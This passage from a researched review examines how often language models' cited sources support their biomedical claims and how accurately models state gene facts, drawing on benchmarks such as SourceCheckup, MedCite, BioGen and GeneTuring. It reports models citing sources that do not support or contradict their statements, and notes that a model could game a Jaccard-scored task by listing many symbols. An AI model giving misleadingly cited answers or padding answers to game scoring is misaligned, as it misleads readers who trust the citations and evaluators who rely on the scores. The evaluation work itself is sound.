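Response-level support is the hardest to achieve because every statement in the answer must be supported. If one answer has all five statements supported and another has four out of five, statement-level support is 90% but response-level support is 50%.

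To check GPT-4's verdicts, the team compared them with those of three doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. Majority verdicts vary less than individual ones, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4 with one doctor at a time. It agreed with individual doctors 81–88% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83–88%). The doctors also reviewed 110 cases in which GPT-4 had found no support for a statement from the search-enabled model, and they confirmed its verdict in 105.

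The published version used 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, a 2024 model, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, and some sources contradicted the statements they were cited for.

The preprint's results for the older GPT-4 with search were almost the same. Only 4% of that model's working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44% for GPT-4 without search. But its average answer contained six statements and fewer than two working sources, and the answers often included information that those sources did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was adding information from its training to what it retrieved.

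### Why unsupported statements cluster

About half of the answers were fully supported, which may seem high given that 30% of statements were not. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, an answer with four statements would be fully supported only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. The rate would be 49% for an answer with two statements, but the answers in the preprint were longer than that, so short answers don't explain the difference. The last column of this table shows the rate expected under independence for an answer of average length.

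| Model (January 2024) | Working addresses | Statements supported | Statements per answer | Answers fully supported | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99% | 69% | 6.2 | 54% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 4.2 | 23% | 3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 3.8 | 14% | under 1% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 3.3 | 12% | under 1% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 2.6 | 8% | under 1% |

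Every model did far better than predicted. Answers vary in length, and accounting for the short ones would raise the predictions somewhat, but hardly from 10% to 54%. The unsupported statements must therefore be concentrated in certain answers.

One reason is that GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them, so every statement in those answers counts as unsupported. If exactly a fifth of the answers had no sources and were as long as the rest, then 87% of the statements in the remaining answers had support, and 68% of those answers were fully supported. If each statement's support were independent of the others', 42% of those answers would be fully supported. Missing sources therefore explain much of the clustering of unsupported statements, but not all.

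Question difficulty probably explains much of the rest. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. A single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were more open-ended and needed several sources.

The missing sources also affect how to read the 30% figure. If a fifth of the answers had none, about two-thirds of the unsupported statements in the preprint had no citation, rather than a misleading one. That is a milder problem, because readers can see that a citation is missing but have to open a source to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Whether a chatbot gives references also depends on the prompt. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a 2026 test of nine chatbots on surgical information, all nine gave references when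 asked, but four, including ChatGPT-5, gave none unprompted.

### Systems designed to cite the medical literature

General chatbots cite whatever web pages they find, but biomedical researchers have also built systems that must cite PubMed. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this, using citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. Suppose the sentence "Clopidogrel blocks P2Y12, and its effect takes days to fade" has three citations, one on the receptor, one on the duration and one on an unrelated drug. Its recall is 100%, because the first two citations support the whole sentence, but its precision is two-thirds, because the third supports none of it.

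The main test used yes/no questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with expert answers. The models also had to explain their answers, and the citations went with the explanations. These are the results for GPT-4o (the August 2024 version):

| Method | Correct yes/no answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then cite the retrieved passages while writing | 93% | 54% | 57% |
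| Answer from memory, then search for sources for each statement | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| MedCite: search first, cite while writing, then search again for each statement | 93% | 85% | 84% |

The first method, the usual form of RAG, had the worst citations. One likely reason is that it searches only for passages that match the question, but the answer then makes several more specific statements, each of which may need its own source.

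Finding sources for a statement also seems to require closer word matching than finding an answer does. In a test with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, citation recall was 78% with BM25, which matches words, and 66% with MedCPT, which matches meaning. For a statement about the peptide chlorotoxin, MedCPT returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin.

Finding a source after the answer is written shows that some paper supports the statement, but not that the model relied on that paper. A search for supporting papers may also miss papers that contradict the statement.

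The largest expert assessment of such systems comes from BioGen, a track of TREC, the search-technology evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. For the 2025 round, Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues set 30 health questions based on requests from the public (*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*). Each answer could have up to 250 words, and each sentence could cite up to three of 26.8 million PubMed abstracts. Experts fully assessed 17 runs, each containing one system's answers to all the questions.

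The share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 23% to 92% across systems, with a median of 69%. Between 1% and 7% contradicted their sentence. Because the systems differed so much, the difficulty of medical questions can't fully explain the low scores.

*Dal@TREC25*, by Arora, Jaiswal and colleagues, describes how one of the teams, from Dalhousie University, tried both searching before writing and writing before searching. In its two fully assessed runs, which searched first, 74% and 86% of citations supported their sentences. In two runs that wrote from memory and then looked for sources, the figures were 54% and 61%, though the experts assessed only some of those answers. Wang and colleagues found the reverse. The difference in search methods may explain this, because the Dalhousie runs that wrote first searched only by meaning, while those that searched first also used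 keywords and a re-ranker.

BioGen also shows that an automated judge can rate citations much more favorably than experts do. Gupta and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, score the same 17 runs, and its median support rate was 94%, compared with the experts' 69%. It gave 97% to the Dalhousie run that the experts had scored at 74%, ranking it slightly above the run they had scored at 86%.

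The language models used as judges in the MedCite study also agreed with doctors less than the doctors agreed with one another. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Doctors scored 0.83 with one another when judging whether a statement had full support and 0.66 when judging single citations. GPT-4o scored about 0.41 with the doctors on both tasks, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored higher, at 0.59 and 0.54. SourceCheckup's 88% is a raw percentage that includes agreement by chance, so it is not directly comparable with these scores. Two judges who each answered "supported" at random 70% of the time would still agree on 58% of cases. The 88% is good evidence for GPT-4 as Wu and colleagues used it, but weak evidence for other judges or prompts.

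### Deep research agents

Reports by deep research agents can contain dozens of links, too many for most readers to check. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, audited the links in reports by 14 models. The 130 research queries covered general topics, so the results apply to biomedicine only by analogy.

Software extracted each claim with its link and fetched the linked page. The audit then tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A language model judged the last two.

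For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claims that the linked page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had almost no dead links, and 94% of its pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim. Because the page is usually on the right topic, a reader who skims it may not notice that the specific claim is missing.

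Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The method may also have lowered the scores. A link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. The judge of topic was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the judge of support had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down. The researchers reviewed 50–100 support verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

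Other audits found different figures. Rao and colleagues cite results from DeepResearch Bench, where the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from the same benchmark, so differences in the models, agents and judging probably explain more of the gap than differences in the questions. In a third test, based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

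The PwC team also varied how many times an agent could use its search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 90% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. The figures for the two-use limit may rest on few citations, since an agent can cite only a handful of pages after two searches, but the decline continues at higher limits, where there should be more citations.

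### Unsupported statements can be true

An unsupported claim can still be true, so none of these figures is an error rate. Omeprazole does weaken clopidogrel, but a checker would mark the sentence citing the CURE trial for this as unsupported. Wu and colleagues chose to measure support because even medical experts can disagree about whether a claim is fully factual, and because readers with a supporting source can judge the claim for themselves.

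Scores for correctness and citation support can differ widely. In one of the BioGen runs, experts found 97% of the answers acceptable, meaning that they answered the question at least partly, but only 29% of the citations supported their sentences. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B retrieved passages, its share of correct yes/no answers rose from 71% to 83%, but citation recall fell from 59% to 49%. With and without retrieval, the same software attached three PubMed abstracts to each statement afterwards. The answers written without retrieval were more often wrong, but they contained more statements with a match in PubMed, and a true statement that doesn't help to answer the question is easy to support.

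A supported statement can also be false, if its source is wrong. As Wu and colleagues point out, a system could get a perfect score just by copying sentences from its sources. So if 30% of statements are unsupported, it doesn't follow that 30% are false, or even that at most 30% are.

The measure does show how often readers can't use a citation to verify a statement. A supporting source gives readers who open it a reason to believe the statement that doesn't depend on the model. Without that support, the statement may still be right, but readers have only the model's answer to rely on. Those who check the source lose time and have to look elsewhere. Those who don't check are worse off than they would be with no citation, because the link makes the statement look verified. A source that contradicts the statement is a more serious problem, since the two can't both be right.

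### Whether the source is good enough

Support scores do not measure the quality of the source. A forum post counts as much as a large clinical trial if both support the statement.

The sources that models choose are often reputable. In the SourceCheckup preprint, GPT-4 with search cited the Mayo Clinic most often (16% of its links), followed by the US government site that hosts PubMed (10%) and the Cleveland Clinic (9%). But a page written for patients, while fine for someone who wants to know the symptoms of carpal tunnel syndrome, is a poor basis for choosing a drug dose. About 85% of the links led to American sites, whose advice may not match the standard of care in other countries.

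The choice of sources can be worse on contested subjects. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal (2026) tested four assistants with 100 claims on topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o more often cited non-credible ones on sensitive topics.

Higher-quality sources do not necessarily support an answer better. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same patient questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. The later answers cited fewer sources, but a larger share of them were of high quality. The share that fully supported the answer rose by less, and that rise was not statistically significant. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 87% to 93%, which was also not statistically significant.

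Whether a reference is adequate also depends on what other studies found. A statement supported by one small trial and contradicted by five larger ones would pass every test of support described here. BioGen had a separate task in which systems looked for abstracts that contradicted a given sentence. Under expert assessment, the organisers' simple baseline did best, but only 8% of the abstracts it offered as contradictory really were. The best systems at finding supporting abstracts reached 68%, counting partial support. Such a system will tend to give readers the evidence for a statement and leave out the evidence against it.

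For now, it is mostly up to readers to judge whether a cited source adequately supports a claim. Peng and Feng list obstacles to doing so, including paywalls, technical language and lack of time, and suggest that a visible citation may make people less likely to check. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how readers behave.

Giving readers the relevant passage along with the link can save them from searching a long paper for one sentence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests models that must back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Software can confirm that a quote appears in the source, and a language model then judges whether it supports the claim. However, a single sentence rarely includes how many patients a study had, how ill they were or what the study compared, so readers still have to open the paper to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

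## Wrong facts about genes

A score for citation support doesn't measure whether a statement is true. For many facts about genes, however, researchers can mark a model's answer right or wrong by checking it against the agreed answer in a curated database. Several of the main databases belong to the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which also runs PubMed.

### What people ask about a gene

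Most questions about a single gene concern its names, position, variants, partners or function. The table gives example answers for CYP2C19, the gene in the clopidogrel reply.

| Question | What the answer is | Example for CYP2C19 |
|---|---|---|
| Official symbol | The short name that a naming committee has approved | CYP2C19 |
| Alias | Another name that appears in papers | P450IIC19 |
| Identifier | A serial number, in this case from the genome database Ensembl | ENSG00000165841 |
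| Location | A chromosome and a position on it | Chromosome 10 |
| Variant | A place where people's DNA differs, with its own "rs" number | rs4244285, the most common cause of a non-working copy |
| Interacting protein | A protein that works with the gene's own protein | The enzyme that supplies it with electrons |
| Function | A description, or terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do | Processes drugs in the liver |

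A model can guess some of these answers from patterns. Genes whose symbols begin with "CYP" code for similar enzymes, so a model that has memorised nothing about CYP2C19 might still describe its function roughly. The model has to have memorised the gene's chromosome and Ensembl number, because they follow no pattern, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

Little-studied genes are the hardest for language models to describe correctly. *LitGene* points out that researchers concentrate on a small subset of genes. A model's training data therefore contains little text about the others. Their names often give no clue to their function, since a predicted gene without an official symbol gets a provisional label made of "LOC" and a number. Retrieval may not help much, because there may be few papers to find and the gene's database entry may be mostly blank.

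### How GeneTuring scores an answer

Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, put 1,600 questions to ten set-ups, including the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions cover 16 tasks. Most involve looking up a fact or matching a piece of DNA, but one asks for the shared function of a set of genes, which requires more interpretation. They collected three answers to each question from each set-up, 48,000 in all, and scored every one by hand.

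The team defines a hallucination as a confident but inaccurate answer to a question that the model has understood. In practice, they count answers that score zero as hallucinations. They don't count an answer such as "I can't determine this" as a hallucination, and they record it separately.

The overall score penalises hallucination. A fully correct answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance or a misunderstood question scores 0, and a wholly wrong answer scores −1. A model that picks one of the 24 human chromosomes at random would average 1/24 − 23/24 = −0.92, much worse than if it abstained. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that this kind of penalty would discourage guessing. The penalty has less effect on yes/no questions, where a coin toss averages 0, the same as abstaining.

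Some answers are partly right. When a question asks for the official symbol behind an alias, a model may offer several names, and Shang and colleagues score these answers with the Jaccard index:

score = names in both the answer and the key / different names in the two combined

Suppose the key is {TP53} and the model answers {TP53, P53}. There are two distinct names across the sets, and one is in both, so the score is 1/2 = 0.5. The model named the right gene but also gave one of its aliases as an official symbol.

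Under this rule, a model can avoid the penalty by listing many symbols. If it lists ten and one is correct, it scores 0.1, and the penalty doesn't apply because the score is above zero. If it had picked one of the ten at random, it would have averaged 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

### Where web access helped

One GeneTuring task gives the model an Ensembl number and asks for the official gene symbol. GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time from memory but right 99% of the time with web access. Its error rate also fell substantially on questions about gene aliases and which chromosome a gene is on. The team tested GPT-4o with web access through ChatGPT's website and without it through OpenAI's programming interface, so the underlying models may have differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

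Web access made almost no difference on two tasks about single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people's DNA differs by one letter. The first task was to name the chromosome a SNP lies on, and the second was to name the gene it belongs to. Without web access, GPT-4o got almost all the chromosome questions wrong.

Shang and colleagues suggest that many web pages list gene names and identifiers but few cover individual SNPs, many of which are rare. The SNPs have entries in NCBI's variant database, but search engines usually don't index specialised databases. A model with web access may therefore still not reach the one page with the answer. Some SNPs, such as rs4244285, appear in many papers because they affect how people respond to drugs. GeneTuring picked its SNPs at random, so its result is weak evidence about the well-known ones that people are more likely to ask about.

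The team built SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o connected to NCBI, to test direct access to databases. GPT-4o first classifies the question. If it is about a SNP, the software requests that SNP's entry from the variant database. If it is about a piece of DNA, the software runs BLAST, a program that finds the most similar sequences on record. GPT-4o then turns the result into a readable answer.

SeqSnap answered every question in both SNP tasks correctly. An rs number leads to a single entry that gives the chromosome and the gene, so the system does not have to rank passages by relevance. SeqSnap also matched 92% of human DNA fragments to the right chromosome, while models without a database connection scored close to zero on that task.

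However, SeqSnap often gave wrong answers when converting Ensembl IDs to gene symbols, although NCBI has that information too. In the workflow Shang and colleagues describe, SeqSnap queries the databases only for questions about SNPs, DNA sequences and genome coordinates, so GPT-4o probably answered the rest without looking them up.

Models often responded that they couldn't match a DNA sequence to a genome, but they rarely declined to convert an Ensembl number. Users therefore got little warning about the Ensembl conversions, which GPT-4o almost always got wrong.

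### How a model queries a database

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, introduced the approach that SeqSnap follows. NCBI lets software query its databases through web addresses. Each address specifies a database, a search term or record number, and what to return. GeneGPT is a method for getting a language model to write these addresses. The original used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. To find the official symbol for an alias, it works like this:

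1. The prompt gives the model worked examples of questions with the addresses that answer them, followed by the new question.
2. The model writes an address that searches the gene database for the alias, then writes an arrow.
3. The arrow tells the surrounding software to pause the model, open the address and paste the result into the text. In this case, the result is a list of record numbers.
4. The model continues from there and writes a second address, which requests the records themselves. The software pastes those in as well.
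5. The model finds the official symbol in the records and writes its answer.

GeneGPT failed every task when its prompt contained only written documentation. It needed just one worked example, about an alias, to do about as well as the full version on everything except matching DNA sequences.

Jin and colleagues tested GeneGPT on an earlier version of GeneTuring that had 50 questions per task. The table compares the GeneGPT version that uses two worked examples to ChatGPT, answering from memory, and to New Bing, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot with web search. A perfect score is 1.

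| Question | ChatGPT, from memory | New Bing, with web search | GeneGPT, with NCBI databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for an Ensembl number | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Official symbol for an alias | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chromosome of a SNP | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gene for a SNP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Genes linked to a disease | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
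| Species a DNA sequence comes from | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

New Bing did better than GeneGPT only on questions about diseases. Many web pages discuss a disease together with its genes, so a search engine can find them easily. GeneGPT's mistakes on this task mostly came from choosing the wrong database, such as searching NCBI's gene database instead of OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. The marking also favoured New Bing somewhat, since people scored its answers by hand while GeneGPT's had to match the key exactly.

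Marking rules can greatly change a score. GeneGPT scored 0.44 for matching DNA fragments to the human genome in Jin and colleagues' 2023 paper, which gave only half a mark for the right chromosome with the wrong position. It scored 91% in the 2025 version of GeneTuring, which gave full marks for the right chromosome but also used a different underlying model.

### Errors that remain with a database

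OpenAI has since retired the models that GeneGPT used. Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, rebuilt two versions of it with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The average score over nine tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.67 in the version that uses the arrow. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write its requests in the expected format, and the system got stuck in a loop. The average rose from 0.54 to 0.78 in the other version, which alternates between reasoning steps and database requests. Most of that version's remaining errors occurred because NCBI did not have the answer or returned so much text that the model lost track of the question.

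Even a well-designed system works only if the model can use it. In *Beyond GeneGPT*, Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) gave two openly available models of similar size GeneGPT's prompt and access to the same databases. In a pilot test with ten questions per task, Qwen2.5 72B averaged 0.89 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.19. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) also reports that GeneGPT's method is less accurate with smaller models.

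Chen and colleagues describe several ways in which Qwen went wrong despite having the right database:

- **A missing setting.** Asked which chromosome RGS16 is on, the model forgot to request results in order of relevance. It received only the first few, and the right gene was not among them.
- **A name with two meanings.** TFA is the official symbol of one gene and an alias of another. The question was about the alias, but NCBI lists matches to official symbols first, and the model chose the wrong gene.
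- **Upper and lower case.** The key gives POC1B-GALNT4 as the official symbol for "GalNAc-T4". The model answered GALNT4, having ignored the difference between capital and small letters.
- **Different versions of the genome.** The model usually found the right chromosome for a piece of DNA, but NCBI often gave the position in a different version of the human reference genome from the one in the key.

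Some of these errors are as much the fault of the test as of the model. TFA can refer to two genes, so the best reply to a question about its official symbol would mention both. GALNT4 is itself an official symbol, so many biologists would accept the model's answer. The errors also show that exact lookup can retrieve a genuine record of the wrong gene when names are similar, as MedCPT did when it confused MAP3K3 with MAP3K7.

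Sometimes the model does everything right and the database still doesn't provide the answer. Jin and colleagues counted 17 errors among the 50 questions about a gene's chromosome, all of this kind, and so did Chen and colleagues. Searching more databases may solve this. Abedini and colleagues built a second system, GenomAgent, that also queries the databases of the gene-naming committee and of the University of California, Santa Cruz. It averaged 0.98 on the three location tasks, compared with 0.88 for the best version of GeneGPT. GenomAgent differs from GeneGPT in other ways too, and the researchers did not test which change raised the score.

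### Little-studied genes and missing records

In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how well models know genes in general, including those that few people study. They generated more than 540,000 questions from database records for over 190,000 human genes. This is many times the number of protein-coding genes because the records include predicted genes and stretches of DNA that resemble genes but no longer work. The team put a sample of 2,710 questions to 27 models, repeating each multiple-choice question with the correct option in every position because models tend to favour certain positions.

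GPT-5 had the highest overall score. Here are the results on five of the eight tasks for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases | 84 | 75 | 85 |
| Chromosome | 54 | 38 | 56 |
| Related proteins | 82 | 85 | 82 |
| Where the gene is active | 55 | 46 | 35 |
| Gene Ontology terms | 43 | 39 | 18 |
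| All eight tasks | 62 | 57 | 56 |

Some older models did better than newer ones. GPT-4o had the best score of the 27 models for chromosomes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59 overall, two points more than its successor. Additional training on biomedical text did not help. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, scored 41, while the general model of the same size scored 48. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain few of the precise, structured facts that these questions require.

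All of the models were much less accurate on genes with LOC labels than on other genes. One likely reason is that their training data contained less about these genes. Another is that a gene symbol often hints at the full name, unlike the number in a LOC label. The test cannot separate the two explanations, so some of the models' advantage on well-studied genes may come from inferring names from symbols rather than from information learned about the genes.

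For some questions, the databases record no answer, so the correct choice is "no right answer". Larger and newer models were generally better at choosing it. Most models chose it more reliably for questions about aliases than for questions about chromosomes. GPT-4o was the best overall.

A blank field in a database means only that nobody has entered a value, so a correct answer could be counted as a hallucination. For example, a gene with no recorded alias may have one in an old paper. The format also makes abstention easier than in an ordinary conversation, because "no right answer" is listed as an option and the model doesn't have to come up with that reply itself.

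### Incomplete lists

When a question has several right answers, models tend to give some of them and leave out the rest. Huang and colleagues measured this for aliases, related proteins and the tissues in which a gene is active, using precision (the share of the model's answers that are right), recall (the share of the right answers that the model gives) and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

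Precision was higher than recall in almost every case, and models' F1 scores differed mostly because their recall differed. Suppose, for example, that a database lists ten related proteins and a model names four of them and nothing else. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 0.57. Every protein it named is correct, but a researcher who relied on the model's list would miss six.

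For questions about which genes are linked to a disease, the GeneTuring benchmark scores an answer only by the share of the correct genes it mentions, so a model could add any number of wrong genes without lowering its score.

### What abstracts add

Huang and colleagues also tested whether literature helps by asking models for a gene's Gene Ontology terms with and without PubMed abstracts about the gene. On average, the abstracts did not improve precision. Recall fell, and the models produced more unsupported terms.

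In this test, a term is "unsupported" if it matches nothing in the official vocabulary. An abstract might describe a protein as helping tumour cells survive stress, and a model might repeat that phrase instead of giving a standard term. The phrase would count as a hallucination even if it were true. Huang and colleagues leave unsupported terms out when they calculate precision, so it can stay the same while the number of these terms goes up. The fall in recall is a clearer sign of harm, because it means the models gave fewer of the correct official terms.

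The team chose abstracts because they were linked to the gene, not because they answered the question. A system that searched for papers on the gene's function might do better, but it would still have to translate their wording into official terms.

The results for free-text descriptions are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with NCBI's own summaries, partly by using ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, ignoring any words in between. In its usual form:

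ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared series / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If an answer and a reference have 50 words each and share a series of 15 words, the score is 30/100 = 0.30. Adding 85 words of accurate detail that the reference lacks lowers the score to 30/185 = 0.16. Adding 85 words of nonsense would lower it by the same amount.

The gene SHOC2 is a similar case. According to NCBI's summary, its protein consists almost entirely of a repeated structure rich in the amino acid leucine and may link the protein RAS to a signalling pathway inside the cell, and mutations in the gene are associated with a disorder similar to Noonan syndrome. With abstracts, ROUGE-L fell for all six models in the example, including by 18% for GPT-4o and 45% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. BERTScore, which compares meaning more loosely, fell by 2% and 12% for these two models.

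GPT-4o's answer became more than twice as long. It now explained that SHOC2 joins with part of an enzyme to remove a chemical tag that keeps the protein Raf inactive, and it mentioned growth factors and a possible role in cancer treatment. These details came from the abstracts, and a biologist might well prefer the longer answer, so the lower score is not evidence that it was less accurate.

But with the abstracts, DeepSeek left out the leucine-rich structure, which it mentioned when answering from memory. Neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek mentioned the disorder, with or without abstracts, although a clinical geneticist would probably look for that first. ROUGE-L combines the penalties for omissions and extra detail in a single number. To separate them, someone would have to list the facts in the reference, check which ones appear in each answer, and check the added facts against the papers.

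### Which questions need a database

*SciHorizon-Gene* tests literature without a database, and GeneTuring mostly tests databases and the web. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it gives the same model the same literature search tool for both kinds of question. The tool searches Europe PMC, a large collection of biomedical papers, and returns the relevant sentences.

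For 91 questions whose answers appear in the full text of a paper but not in its abstract, GPT-5.4 was right 18% of the time from memory and 79% of the time with the literature tool. For questions that require a database entry, its accuracy was 38% without the tool and 36% with it, and GPT-4o's was 20% and 18%. GPT-4o attempted fewer questions with the tool, but a larger share of its answers were right. The tool was tested on only about 80% of the full set of questions used without it, so the small declines may not be real. Still, there is no sign of the large improvement that the tool produced on the full-text questions.

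Web access does not solve the problem. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes 86 harder questions about the contents of biological databases, which were among the most difficult in the benchmark even when models could search the web and run code. The highest score on the leaderboard of Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark, is 45%, for a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. To answer, a model has to find the right database, understand how it is organised and choose among records with similar names. Specialised tools help. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with built-in database searches that raised the average score of four models on these questions from 3% to about 30%.

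A database is the best place to look up official gene symbols, identifiers, chromosome positions and the gene that a SNP belongs to. It is also the better source for official Gene Ontology terms and complete lists of aliases, because papers use other wording for the terms and no single paper is likely to list every alias. Web search is often good enough for the name of a well-known gene.

Literature is the better source for how a protein works, how strong the evidence is, and in which tissues or patients researchers have studied it, details that a short database summary often leaves out. Either source can be better for questions about diseases, as New Bing's advantage over GeneGPT suggests, and for questions about which proteins interact. Databases list many interactions, but someone who doubts one has to read the experiments. In a test reported in *EMBL AI Librarian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used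 the literature to judge claims about interactions. In the simplest set-up, it agreed with experts on 51% of claims when it searched PubMed and another index, and on 66% with the specialised tool, so the quality of the search matters here too.

Questions about what a variant does usually need both a database and papers. A database can match the rs number to a gene, but papers may not use that number. For example, the CYP2C19 variant rs4244285 also appears as CYP2C19*2 and 681G>A. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) deals with this by listing each variant's names, including its position in two versions of the genome, before searching.

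Without evidence about the variant itself, a model may substitute facts about a nearby gene. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) reports an informal check of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on rs6983267, a variant near the cancer gene MYC. All three confidently mixed well-known facts about MYC with claims about which proteins attach to the DNA at that exact position. None of the answers mentioned that a protein can be present in a tissue without attaching at that position. A check of one variant does not show how common the error is. For most rare variants, a database can supply the location, but the effect may not have been studied, and an accurate answer would have to include that.

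## Imprecise explanations of mechanism and misplaced confidence

A reader can look up a gene's chromosome in a database. An explanation of how a gene affects a disease is harder to check because it usually involves several causes and effects, and it can get the biology wrong even when it names all the right genes.

### How a causal explanation goes wrong

A mechanistic explanation is a chain of causal steps from a starting point, such as a drug or a mutation, to an outcome, such as fewer heart attacks. In each step, a cause increases or decreases something. A step may hold only under certain conditions, such as in one species, in one cell type or at one dose.

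For example, the protein PCSK9 raises cholesterol in two steps. It makes liver cells destroy their LDL receptors, which take LDL ("bad") cholesterol out of the blood. With fewer receptors, the liver removes less LDL, so more stays in the blood. To get the overall direction, write + for an increase and − for a decrease, then multiply:

PCSK9 → LDL receptors (−)

LDL receptors → LDL in the blood (−)

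overall: (−) × (−) = +

If a model reverses the first step, the product becomes negative. A reader would conclude that PCSK9 lowers cholesterol and that blocking it is a bad idea, when doctors prescribe PCSK9 blockers to lower cholesterol. If the model reverses both steps, the product is positive again, and the answer reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons.

The table gives an example of this error and of several others.

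| Error | What a model might write | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | PCSK9 protects LDL receptors | PCSK9 makes liver cells destroy them |
| Association stated as cause | HDL ("good") cholesterol prevents heart attacks | People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, but several drugs that raise HDL did not prevent any |
| Skipped step | Statins lower blood cholesterol because they block its production in the liver | Liver cells respond to the shortage by making more LDL receptors, which take LDL out of the blood |
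| Wrong species | Fibrates, which lower blood fats, cause liver cancer | They do in rats and mice, but studies have not shown this in people |
| Wrong cell type | The signalling protein TGF-β makes cells multiply | It can do this to fibroblasts, which build connective tissue, but it stops most epithelial cells, which line organs, from multiplying |
| Wrong dose | Daily low-dose aspirin treats joint inflammation | Low doses make clots less likely, but treating inflammation takes much higher doses |

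The statement about statins is true but incomplete. A reader who doesn't know about the receptors can't work out why statins do much less for people born without working ones.

These errors are easy to miss because the vocabulary is right. In "PCSK9 protects LDL receptors", for example, only the verb is wrong. A keyword search would return much the same passages for the correct and incorrect versions, so finding papers that match a claim's wording does little to confirm the direction of the effect it describes.

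### Explaining what a set of genes does

Experiments often produce a list of genes, such as those whose activity changes after a drug treatment, and biologists then want to know what the genes do together. The usual method, enrichment analysis, compares the list with the gene sets in a database such as the Gene Ontology and reports any that overlap with it more than expected by chance. This method cannot identify a function that isn't in the database.

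*Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Methods*, January 2025) tested whether language models could name the shared function of a set of genes from memory. The prompt listed the genes and asked for an analysis, a short name for their shared function and a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the genes had too little in common, the model was to give a score of 0 and the name "System of unrelated proteins".

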